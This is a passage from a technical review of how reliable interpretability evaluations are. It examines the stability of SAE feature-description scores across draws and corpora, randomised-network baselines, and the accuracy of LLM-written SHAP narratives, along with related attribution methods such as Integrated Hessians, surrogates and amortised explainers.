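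A researcher who picks the ten best-described learned features for closer study would therefore probably get a different ten after another draw. This can happen even when the ICC is good. With a different describing model, detection on Pythia had an ICC of 0.75, but the two top-ten lists shared only about one learned feature.

### Why new passages change the score

The new draws changed the scores more than they changed the descriptions. For one learned feature on Pythia, three of the five draws led to the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Since the description was the same, the difference must have come from the scoring, and van der Ben and colleagues attribute it to the passages used. This would also explain why rewording did so little harm, because they scored every wording on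 the same passages.

The simulation score may be noisy because it relies on few data points. The paper defines it as a token-by-token comparison, but the scoring prompt calls for one number per passage. If the correlation used 20 passages, as detection did, predictions unrelated to the activations would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Within a single draw on Pythia, the scores had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35, so much of the variation between learned features could be such noise.

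The detection score has a different weakness, which is that it can change only in steps of 0.05, because the scoring model gives yes-or-no answers on ten passages of each kind. Within each draw on Pythia, the standard deviation of the scores across learned features was 0.05 to 0.06, or about one step. Many learned features must have tied, so one different answer from the scoring model could move a learned feature above or below all those it had tied with.

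The near-zero ICCs for simulation and purity also have a less obvious cause. The version of the ICC used for the draws falls whenever a new draw raises or lowers all the scores together, even if their order stays the same. This seems to have happened, because the averages moved almost in parallel on the two models:

| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
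| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Independent random draws for two different networks would be unlikely to produce such similar patterns. The patterns may be similar because each draw took passages from the same positions in every learned feature's activation ranking. The common shift is enough to explain the negative ICC for simulation, though van der Ben and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the rankings were less consistent than chance.

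Even after removing the shift, a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives ICCs of only 0.01 to 0.12 for simulation and purity. This low reliability is consistent with the top-ten lists, which a common shift can't affect.

Averaging over several draws would make the scores more reliable. If the errors in different draws are independent, the average of m draws has the reliability

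$$\mathrm{ICC}_m = \frac{m\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1 + (m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

Reaching an ICC of 0.75 for detection would take about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. The Pythia experiment used about five language model calls per learned feature per draw, so scoring all 16,384 learned features in the dictionary with 14 draws would take about 1.1 million calls.

### Warning signs that don't work

The average score over all learned features can stay the same while the individual scores change. Detection scores on Pythia averaged between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, even though their ICC was only 0.18. van der Ben and colleagues conclude that stable averages hide the instability. This is true for detection and fuzzing, but average simulation and purity scores varied so much between draws that anyone who ran more than one would have noticed the instability.

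Comparing the descriptions doesn't reveal the problem either, because they were very similar whether or not their scores agreed. Van der Ben and colleagues converted each description into a vector with a language model and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors. The average similarity between draws was 0.89 on Pythia and 0.88 on Apertus. It was about 0.95 between wordings and about 0.83 between corpora.

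However, a similarity above 0.8 doesn't show that two descriptions mean the same thing. For one learned feature on Apertus, the four corpora led to descriptions of titles and headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions and assembly code. These descriptions have almost nothing in common, but their average similarity was 0.81. To be evidence of stability, the measure would need a baseline from descriptions of unrelated learned features.

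van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the evaluation with new draws and report the ICC or the top-k overlap. They suggest treating a score with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap is less than twice the chance level. They also want every paper to name its corpus and describing model, and to state how many passages and draws it used.

### When corpora disagree for good reasons

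How interpretable a learned feature is shouldn't depend on which sample is drawn from a corpus, but it might depend on the corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a feature may respond to a topic that is common in one corpus and rare in another. For one learned feature in Pythia, the descriptions were about bacteria and diseases with the three ordinary text corpora, but about computer viruses with GitHub. The simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, so both descriptions may have been partial accounts of a broader concept of infection.

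In other cases, changing the corpus also lowered the score. Another learned feature in Pythia had a description about products and services on the Pile, with a simulation score of 0.81. On Wikipedia, its description was about disclosures and directives, and the score fell to 0.44. The Wikipedia description may be worse, or the feature may respond to two different things.

The corpus also determines which learned features a researcher can score. Of the 300 candidates on Pythia, 258 were active in the Pile sample, 215 in the Wikipedia sample, and 190 in all four samples. Two papers that use different corpora may therefore report averages over different sets of learned features.

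van der Ben and colleagues argue that real differences in subject matter can't explain all of the disagreement, because it persisted between the Pile and C4, which they describe as general web text. This is a reasonable point, but the Pile also contains academic papers and code, so the two corpora aren't interchangeable. A stronger reason for doubt is that each corpus brings its own passages. The corpus experiment therefore includes the kind of noise that made the scores unreliable within a single corpus, and the low ICCs can't separate it from real differences. Several draws from each corpus would be needed to tell them apart.

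### Comparing SAE architectures

Researchers often use description scores to decide which kind of SAE is best. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three architectures and estimated how much of the variance in scores came from the architecture, corpus, draw, describing model and wording. Architecture accounted for 3% or less in every case except detection on Apertus, where it was 15%. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the architecture for 2%.

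They conclude that pipeline choices matter more than architecture, but these percentages aren't comparable. On Pythia, average simulation scores differed by up to 0.14 between corpora and by up to 0.15 between architectures. These similar differences can't explain why the corpus accounts for 19 times as much variance. Most of the corpus's share must come from individual learned features whose scores rose or fell when the corpus changed. The analysis can't measure that kind of change between architectures, because they have different learned features.

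When a researcher compares averages over hundreds of learned features, changes in individual scores largely cancel, so the shift in the average matters more. With simulation, the average varied by 0.65 between draws on Pythia, far more than between architectures, so a comparison of architectures based on different draws would be worthless. With detection, the average varied by about 0.02 both between draws and between architectures.

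For detection on Apertus, architecture appeared to matter more than the draw. BatchTopK averaged 0.70 and the other two architectures averaged 0.62, while new draws changed the average by only 0.005. But in the experiment on the models that write descriptions, BatchTopK averaged 0.62 with Gemini Flash, apparently under the same settings. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is as large as the one between architectures. Its broader warning against comparing scores across papers is therefore sound, even though its variance percentages understate how much architecture matters.

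### Descriptions of a network that has learned nothing

Even a perfectly repeatable score would not show that the SAE had found anything the network uses. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) set the weights of Pythia models of many sizes at random, trained SAEs on the activations and had a language model describe the learned features. In many settings, the description scores and the measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were similar to those for trained networks.

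Because the scores were similar for trained and randomised networks, a high average score is weak evidence that SAEs found something in a trained network. A network with nothing to find can produce one too. The result doesn't imply that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. In the usual test with randomised weights, an explanation fails if it stays the same, but here only the scores were similar, and the descriptions may have changed completely.

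A random network can still have describable learned features because its input is real text. The word "firm" produces different activations from the word "healthy" even with random weights. An SAE may therefore learn a direction that is active mainly on "firm". Describing that direction as "the word 'firm'" would be correct but would reveal nothing about what the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks, along with measures of how abstract a learned feature is. Such measures would help if SAEs trained on random networks mostly learn features for particular words.

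Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and also measured the stability of the learned features across training seeds. Some of the random network's features had high detection scores, but few of these reappeared when the researchers trained another SAE. A large share of the trained network's features did reappear. Stability across seeds therefore distinguished the two networks where high detection scores did not.

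One possible reason is that GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while these SAEs had only 16,384 learned features, so some tokens must share a feature. Training leads a network to treat certain words alike, but in a random network the groups would be largely arbitrary and could change with every seed.

### What descriptions reveal about stability

Description scores give some information about whether a learned feature will reappear, although they can't show that it is real. Gerasimov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, describe and score the learned features of an SAE for the trained GPT-2. Stable learned features, which reappear in nearly every SAE, were 4.5 times as likely to get a perfect detection score as unstable ones, which reappear in almost none.

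The detection score is the percentage of correct answers, not an AUC, and chance performance may be well above 50%. According to the paper, 12 of the 14 passages used for scoring came from sampling methods that tend to select activating text. If all 12 contained an activation, a scoring model that always answered yes would be right 86% of the time. Stable and unstable learned features went through the same procedure, so the comparison between them is more informative than the scores.

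The descriptions of stable and unstable learned features also differed in content. Among descriptions with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of those for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. Typical unstable features responded to fragments such as "Tro" at the start of a word, and some responded to several fragments with no obvious connection, such as "Rum", "mist" and "of". Stable features more often responded to expressions with a shared function, such as "no longer" and related negations.

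Gerasimov and colleagues then gave 50 descriptions from each group to OpenAI's GPT-5, labelled 0 or 1 with no explanation of what the labels meant. GPT-5 labelled 88 of another 100 descriptions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 94%. Gerasimov and colleagues treat the experiment as a lightweight diagnostic, not a main result.

The test was also easier than the task a user would face. It had equal numbers of stable and unstable learned features, but in the full dictionary about 52% were stable and 10% were unstable. If GPT-5 were right 88% of the time on each group, only about 59% of the learned features it labelled unstable would be unstable. This ignores the remaining 38%, which reappeared in some SAEs but not others and weren't in the test.

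These results are compatible with those of Heap and colleagues. A description can indicate that a learned feature responds to word fragments, and such features tend to be unstable. But GPT-5 learned this pattern from a network in which the researchers had already identified the stable and unstable features. A user with one SAE and no stability labels would have to assume that the pattern also holds for other networks.

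### Testing a description on new text

Another way to evaluate a description is to have a language model write new text that fits it and check whether the learned feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma-2-9B. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing learned features, described the feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about HTML buttons that fitted this description produced no activation, but a text that fitted a narrower description, about the programming language Dart, produced an activation of 136, above the recorded maximum of 81.

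The Neuronpedia description is plausible, and passages about Dart might well have led to it. He and colleagues chose this example themselves, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. They compared describing models more systematically, measuring how well each model's descriptions helped a language model write text that activated the right learned feature. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the default Neuronpedia descriptions, written by GPT-4o-mini, scored 21%, while those by GPT-5 scored 39% and those by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40%. Changing the describing model can therefore nearly double the score for the same SAE.

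He and colleagues also used such tests to train a describing model. The model generated several descriptions of each learned feature, and another language model wrote texts to match each description. They then trained the describing model to prefer the description whose texts produced the highest activation over one whose texts produced clearly lower activation. After two rounds, its descriptions scored 46%. Some improvement was expected, because the training rewarded almost the same thing that this score measures. The reward also depended on the single strongest activation, so a description that covered only one of a feature's several triggers could still score well. But the new descriptions also scored higher than the default ones, 71% compared with 63%, on a separate measure of how well they captured the feature's effect on the model's output.

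This second measure is more useful for the problem that Heap and colleagues identified. In a random network, text containing "firm" would still activate the learned feature for that word, so the description could pass a test based only on activation. Changing the learned feature and measuring the effect on the output comes closer to testing what the network does with the feature.

### Using one SAE to explain another

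The second method doesn't have to be a language model. Leask and colleagues (2025) decomposed the learned features of one SAE with another, called a meta-SAE. The decoder of the original SAE has a direction v_i for each learned feature, and the meta-SAE rewrites it as a sum of a few directions u_j from a dictionary of its own:

$$v_i \approx \sum_j c_{ij}\,u_j$$

Most of the coefficients c_ij are zero. For instance, a learned feature for French painters might split into one direction for France and another for painting. If such a decomposition works, the original learned features aren't the smallest meaningful units. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues also found that learned features change with dictionary size and that some can be merged across dictionaries.

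A meta-SAE's features depend on its own training seed as well as the original SAE's. A meta-SAE also has much less training data, because each learned feature provides only one example. An SAE for GPT-2 might train on a billion activations, but a meta-SAE for its dictionary would train on only 16,384 directions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on less data, the learned features were less stable, and the same could be true of meta-SAEs.

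The meta-SAE also gives rare learned features more influence. An ordinary SAE learns most from directions that are active often. But if a meta-SAE receives each direction once, a learned feature active on 0.2% of tokens counts as much as one active on 5%. Unstable learned features tend to be rare, so they would have more weight than in the original training.

A meta-SAE also cannot easily recover directions that the original SAE mixed together. If two SAEs divide the same plane along different pairs of directions, a meta-SAE for either dictionary receives only that dictionary's pair, which contains no information about which pair the network uses.

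To measure both the noise inherited from the original SAE and the noise added by the meta-SAE, a researcher would have to train several original SAEs with different seeds, and then several meta-SAEs on each.

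## Experiments that apply a second method to attribution scores

A table of SHAP values means little to someone unfamiliar with the method, so several research groups use a language model to turn the table into a short narrative. The narrative is the second stage of a two-stage explanation. Researchers can check it more strictly than a description of a learned feature, because the table contains the correct ranks and signs.

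### Explingo's writer and grader

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) built a system with two parts, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One part, the Narrator, receives the input features with the largest SHAP values, along with each feature's value and contribution. If a house has a 983-square-foot second floor with a contribution of 16,217, the Narrator might write that the second floor adds about $16,200 to the predicted price. The user can also supply a few hand-written narratives as examples of the preferred style.

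The Grader then gives the narrative four scores. Accuracy is 1 if everything the narrative mentions matches the SHAP explanation, and 0 otherwise. Completeness falls if the narrative omits an input feature, its value or the direction of its effect. Fluency measures how closely the style matches the user's examples, and conciseness depends on the number of words.

Zytek and colleagues tested the accuracy score on 50 narratives that people had already labelled. The Grader agreed with 48 of the labels (96%). It missed one of the 16 inaccurate narratives and rejected one of the 34 accurate ones. But Zytek and colleagues had adjusted the Grader's instructions on these same narratives until agreement reached at least 95%, so agreement would probably be lower on new narratives. Because only 16 narratives were inaccurate, the share of inaccurate narratives the Grader misses could be anywhere from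 below 1% to about 30%.

With the simplest instructions and no examples, every narrative got full marks for accuracy, but the style scores were low. Adding five hand-written examples improved the style but lowered the accuracy score to 78%. The Grader may have caused some of that drop. In the two best settings, one set of narratives about malware scored 0% for accuracy. The examples for that set used words such as "larger", which the Grader couldn't check without averages. It also rejected a correct narrative about a mushroom whose lack of odour had made the model more likely to predict that it was poisonous. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 95% for these two settings, but its separate figures for the nine sets of narratives average about 80%, so the 95% can't be a plain average of them.

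### Checking rank, sign and value

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, replaced the overall verdict with separate measures. A language model writes a narrative about the four input features with the largest SHAP values. GPT-4o then reads the narrative without the SHAP table and extracts each feature's rank, the sign of its effect and any value mentioned. An ordinary program compares these with the table. For n input features, rank accuracy is

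$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[r_j = r_j^*\bigr]$$

where r_j is the rank of input feature j in the narrative and r_j* is its rank in the table. Sign and value accuracy work the same way, except that value accuracy ignores features whose value the narrative doesn't mention. If a narrative swaps the second and third of four input features, two ranks are wrong and rank accuracy is 50%.

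The extraction adds another language model to the chain, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested it separately. It found errors in all 60 narratives written from scrambled tables. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives written by people, and 7 of these contained a mistake or an ambiguous passage.

They then repeated the writing and extraction four times. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates over the four runs.

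| Writer | Wrong ranks | Wrong signs | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5–9.6% | 1.3–1.7% | 1.3–3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.2–12.1% | 1.2–1.7% | 1.6–1.8% |
| Mistral Large | 13.3–16.2% | 0.4–1.7% | 1.1–1.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.1–18.0% | 3.8% | 0–0.6% |
| People | 3.4–6.4% | 2.5–2.9% | 4.6–6.7% |

If the human narratives stayed the same in all four runs, their range of three percentage points for ranks comes entirely from the extraction. The range for GPT-4o is more than twice as wide, so its narratives probably varied between runs, in addition to the extraction. This happened at temperature zero, the setting at which a language model's output varies least.

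In another test, the language models were given false tables, with the order of the four input features reversed and every sign flipped. In the resulting narratives, 15% to 31% of the signs matched the original table, because the language models had restored the direction that made sense. Almost none would have matched if the narratives had followed the false tables. In the data on student performance, the models restored the direction most often for the number of past failures.

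In this experiment, the corrections were right only because Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had falsified the tables. A real model might have learned that past failures raise a student's chance of passing, perhaps from a quirk in its training data. An auditor would want to know this, but the narrative could report the opposite.

### Error rates in 2026

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, added a correction step in which the system extracts the ranks, signs and values from each draft, compares them with the SHAP table and sends the errors back to the writer. They used 100 predictions by random forests on five datasets, again with four input features per narrative. In one experiment, each language model wrote its own first draft and could then revise it twice.

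| Language model | Wrong ranks, first draft | Wrong ranks, final draft | Wrong signs, first draft | Wrong signs, final draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.0% | 0% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 7.0% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 23.0% | 7.5% | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.7% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The first drafts aren't clearly better than those from 2024, although the two studies used different datasets and extraction models. The improvement comes mainly from checking and revising. All five language models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may make fewer errors.

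The main experiment started from 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model, about 30 of which contained an error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a simple list of errors as feedback, this number fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. There was more room for improvement than in a typical batch, because He and Martens deliberately chose the worst of four.

The same extraction step provides both the feedback and the final score, so the system revises each narrative against the test that later scores it. Extraction errors therefore limit how far the score can improve. In a longer experiment with nine revisions, accuracy stopped improving after about two revisions for most of the language models. At the end, eight of Claude Sonnet 4.5's narratives were still marked wrong, six of them because of extraction mistakes.

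Reading the same text again could also change the result. Llama 3.3 extracted the ranks from the same 100 narratives in five experiments, and the measured accuracy ranged from 84.7% to 87.5%. Letting five language models vote on the ranks helped in most settings, but their errors weren't independent. In four of the 18 wrong votes that He and Martens examined, all five models had made a mistake.

GPT-5 and Claude described longer lists less accurately. With eight input features instead of four, GPT-5's final rank errors rose from 3% to 17%, and Claude's from 4% to 6%.

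Some versions of the system included a second language model that suggested changes to improve the text's flow. Its suggestions sometimes included discussing all the helpful factors together, which breaks the order of importance. With the second model included, Claude's rank errors rose from 9.5% to 14% over two revisions, and Mistral's from 10% to 25%.

### Agreement with the scores and with the model

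All these error rates treat the SHAP table as correct, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge. This limits what the rates can establish, because a narrative can reproduce an unstable ranking without error.

For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, 43% of pairs of SHAP runs had different leading input features. Two narratives that reported their tables without error would therefore disagree on the leading feature just as often. If the writer independently got that feature wrong in 3% of narratives, the disagreement would rise to about 46%, so a better writer could reduce it by only about three percentage points.

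Rank accuracy can encourage false precision. Suppose two input features have scores of 0.10 and 0.09, close enough for a rerun to reverse them. It would be most accurate to say that they matter about equally, but a program that requires a rank for each feature may count this as an error. In a football example from He and Martens, a narrative that described the effect of ball possession as slight was hard to score, but a revised version that described it as the "second most impactful" factor passed. The revision described the table more clearly but didn't make the order any more certain.

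Surveying readers doesn't test either kind of agreement. In *Tell Me a Story!* (2025), Martens and colleagues surveyed people about SHAPstories, narratives that a language model writes from SHAP values. More than 90% of the general audience found them convincing. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues point out that such surveys measure users' preferences, not faithfulness. A narrative that wrongly changes a strange sign to a sensible one may well convince more readers than one that reports the sign correctly.

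Language models that judge explanation quality have a similar problem. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) generated 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's electricity use. Each was written with access to SHAP values, LIME scores or no attribution scores. Two language models then rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Scores given to the writer | Accuracy | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average of four criteria |
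|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| None | 4.49 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |

Lukassen and colleagues define accuracy as faithfulness to the attribution scores, but explanations written without the scores received almost the same accuracy rating as those written with them. The judges may have compared the explanations written without scores with other information in the prompt, such as last week's consumption. Either way, a high rating is little evidence that an explanation matches its attribution scores, let alone the forecasting model. The explanations covered only three weeks of data, so the small differences between the rows may not hold in other data.

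None of these experiments reran both stages together. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues repeated the writing but kept the SHAP values fixed. Their study and one by He and Martens also applied SHAP's tree method, which doesn't sample coalitions, to fixed random forests, so the first stage could pass little or no noise to the second. Lukassen and colleagues used LIME, which does sample, but their procedure computes each prediction's scores once and reuses them.

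No one therefore appears to have measured what share of the variation between narratives comes from SHAP. A nested experiment could measure it by generating several narratives from each of several SHAP runs and recording which three input features come first in each narrative.

### Quality by round of refinement

A language model can also keep working on its explanation. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, tested this with rice yields from 28 fields in Japan. They trained a random forest on 66 seasonal records and gave Claude Sonnet 4 a SHAP plot of the 20 most important input features. Claude then wrote advice for farmers, which they call round 0.

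In each of the next ten rounds, Claude looked for gaps in its advice, wrote code for further analyses of the farm data, and rewrote the advice with the new results. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models then scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7, in random order and without knowing which round each came from.

| Evaluators | Round 0 | Best round | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
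| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

By round 10, the crop scientists rated the advice lower than the first version. They used seven criteria, including clarity, practicality and scientific credibility, but none measured whether the advice matched the SHAP values.

Part of the early improvement came from details that the SHAP values couldn't have supplied. The round 0 advice on temperature had no numbers. The round 3 version recommended a water depth of 3–5 cm in cool periods, although water depth wasn't one of the 37 input features. This may be sound farming advice from the language model's general knowledge, but it doesn't explain the random forest. Specificity was also the criterion on which the crop scientists' scores rose most.

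Later rounds added economic advice, although the data contained no prices or costs. The language models gave round 9 an average of 6.93 out of 7 for attention to costs. The crop scientists' scores on this criterion also rose, but their average for conciseness fell from a high of 4.83 to 2.33 in round 10.

Yamaguchi and colleagues compare the pattern to the bias-variance trade-off, with too little detail in the early rounds and too much unsupported reasoning in the later ones. This is only an analogy, because they ran the sequence of rounds once. All 26 evaluators scored the same 11 texts, so the differences between their scores don't show how much the texts would vary in another run, where the best version might come in round 2 or round 6.

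He and Martens's narratives didn't deteriorate in the same way, even after nine revisions. Their system compared every draft with the SHAP table and, in that experiment, stopped revising a narrative once it found no errors. Claude's rice advice had no such check, and the new analyses described the farm data instead of the random forest. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that refinement is safer when each round checks the text against the original scores.

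### Integrated gradients applied to itself

Some second steps are purely numerical. For a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x, integrated gradients gives input feature i the score

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This score is itself a function of the input, so the same method can explain it. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) call the result Integrated Hessians in *Explaining Explanations*. For two different input features i and j, it measures how much j contributes to the score of i:

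$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

An adapted version of the earlier pair of models with equal Shapley values shows this. One model calculates the risk of default as 0.30 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.20AB and the other as 0.30 + 0.30A + 0.20B, where A is 1 for an applicant with late payments and B is 1 for one with high debt. For an applicant with both problems and a baseline with neither, integrated gradients also gives both models scores of 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B.

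Applying the method again distinguishes the two models. The second derivative is 0.20 in the first model and the double integral of αβ is 1/4, so each input feature contributes 0.05 to the other's score. In the second model, the contribution is zero. Integrated Hessians can detect this difference because it uses the model's derivatives along the path.

The term 0.20AB adds 0.20 to the risk only when both problems are present, but the two cross terms add up to 0.10. The method assigns the other 0.10 to the input features' own terms, so a reader who took the cross terms as the whole joint effect would underestimate it by half.

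Networks with ReLU units cause a further difficulty because each unit's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at an input of zero. The second derivative doesn't exist at that point and is zero everywhere else. For example, a model that computes max(0, A + B − 1) outputs 1 if both problems are present and 0 otherwise, so its output is entirely a joint effect. Evaluating the formula with ordinary derivatives gives zero for both cross terms. The two own terms add up to only about 0.31, although all the terms should add up to 1.

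Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called SoftPlus:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\kappa(z) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\kappa z}\bigr)$$

A larger κ brings the curve closer to the original unit but makes the bend sharper, so the program needs more points along the path. With κ = 10, the curve's value at the bend is 0.07 instead of zero, so the explanation describes a slightly different network. This calculation needs no random sampling, so any error from the smoothing will be the same on every run.

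### Surrogate models and clusters

Analysts sometimes train a simple model to imitate a complex one and apply SHAP to the imitation, called a surrogate. Because Shapley values are linear in the model, the resulting error has an exact form. If g is the surrogate for f and both explanations use the same background sample,

$$\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g) = \phi_i(f - g)$$

The error in each score is the Shapley value of the part of the model that the surrogate missed. Suppose the four combinations of late payments and high debt are equally common, and an analyst fits a linear surrogate to the credit model with the joint term. The best fit is 0.25 + 0.30A + 0.20B, which explains 93% of the variance. For an applicant who has late payments but little debt, compared with one who has neither problem, the correct score for late payments is 0.20. The surrogate gives 0.30, which is 50% too high despite the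 close fit.

The rice study has a measured example of a similar chain, though Yamaguchi and colleagues don't present it as one. A neural network estimated yields from drone images, and a random forest learned to predict those estimates from soil, weather and farming records. The random forest isn't strictly a surrogate, because it uses different inputs from the network, but its SHAP values still explain a model trained on another model's output.

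The forest explained 75% of the variance in the estimated yields when the researchers tested it on one record at a time, so its typical error was about half the standard deviation of the yields. The 75% may be too high, because the training data could include the same field in other years. The final forest explained 96% of the variance in its training data, and the SHAP plot used the same records. Some patterns in the plot could therefore reflect overfitting, which a farmer reading the advice couldn't see.

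Clustering adds a different risk because the groups themselves can change from one sample to the next. An analyst might sort applicants into groups, train a classifier to predict the groups and use SHAP to find which features separate them. High accuracy shows only that the classifier can reproduce the groups. If income and debt are spread evenly over a circular region, a clustering algorithm that must form two groups can cut through the centre in any direction. One sample may produce a cut by income and another a cut by debt. The classifier can learn either cut almost perfectly, and SHAP will correctly rank income first for one sample and debt first for the other.

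### Explainers trained on noisy scores

A second method can also make attribution scores less noisy. An amortised explainer is a model that learns to predict attribution scores directly from the input, so it can explain new cases without a long calculation. It can be trained on scores from a noisy method. In *Stochastic Amortization* (2024), Covert, Kim and colleagues show that this training tolerates high levels of noise and is often about ten times as fast as existing approaches.

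The reason lies in the squared error that the explainer minimises in training. Let φ(x) be the correct score for input x. A noisy estimate of it has an average error b(x), its bias, and a variance s²(x) over repeated runs. If the explainer predicts a(x), its expected squared error on such estimates is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(x) - \hat\phi(x))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(x) - \phi(x) - b(x))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2(x)\bigr]$$

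The explainer's predictions do not affect the last term, so the best possible prediction is φ(x) + b(x). If the training scores are unbiased, this is the correct score, and the explainer can learn it even if every training score is poor.

This works because similar inputs have similar scores, so the explainer can combine information from many of them. A linear explainer shows how much this can help. If it has p adjustable weights and learns from N noisy scores, and the correct scores really are a linear function of the input, the noise leaves its predictions on the training inputs with an average variance of

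$$\frac{p\,s^2}{N}$$

With 100 weights and 10,000 training scores, the variance is 1% of the original, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 falls to 0.002. Without the explainer, the same precision would take 100 runs per input, or a million in total, while the explainer needs only one per input. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the explainer draws on 10,000 separate explanations rather than one.

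Yang and colleagues trained an explainer for text classifiers. They report that it learned efficiently even with 10% of the training data, but was less faithful to the classifier than the slower methods. If those methods include Shapley Value Sampling, which supplied its training scores, then the explainer's prediction errors reduced faithfulness more than averaging out noise improved it. The explainer is still useful for its speed, but it doesn't show that a second stage can improve on its source.

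Noise in the comparison scores also makes such explainers hard to evaluate. Yang measured the explainer's rank correlation with one run of the sampling method, but two runs of that method have a correlation of only 0.84 with each other on Yelp and 0.75 on MNLI. If the errors in different runs are independent, even perfectly correct scores would have a correlation of only about √0.84 = 0.92 with a single run on Yelp, and 0.87 on MNLI. A measured correlation of 0.80 would therefore understate how closely an explainer matches the correct scores.

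Training an explainer on attribution scores doesn't remove bias in the scores. If Kernel SHAP samples too few coalitions and shrinks every word's score towards zero, the explainer will learn the shrunken scores. If all the training scores use the same 100 background rows, the explainer will also reproduce whatever is unusual about those rows. If each score uses a new random draw of rows, the differences between draws act as noise and largely average out.

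The explainer also adds errors. It may be too simple to represent the correct scores, or it may give an unusual applicant the scores of more typical ones. More training data can reduce the second kind of error, but only if the data include similar applicants. The explainer's training seed can also affect its predictions. Rerunning a trained explainer won't reveal this variation, so measuring it requires training several explainers, each on a new set of noisy scores.
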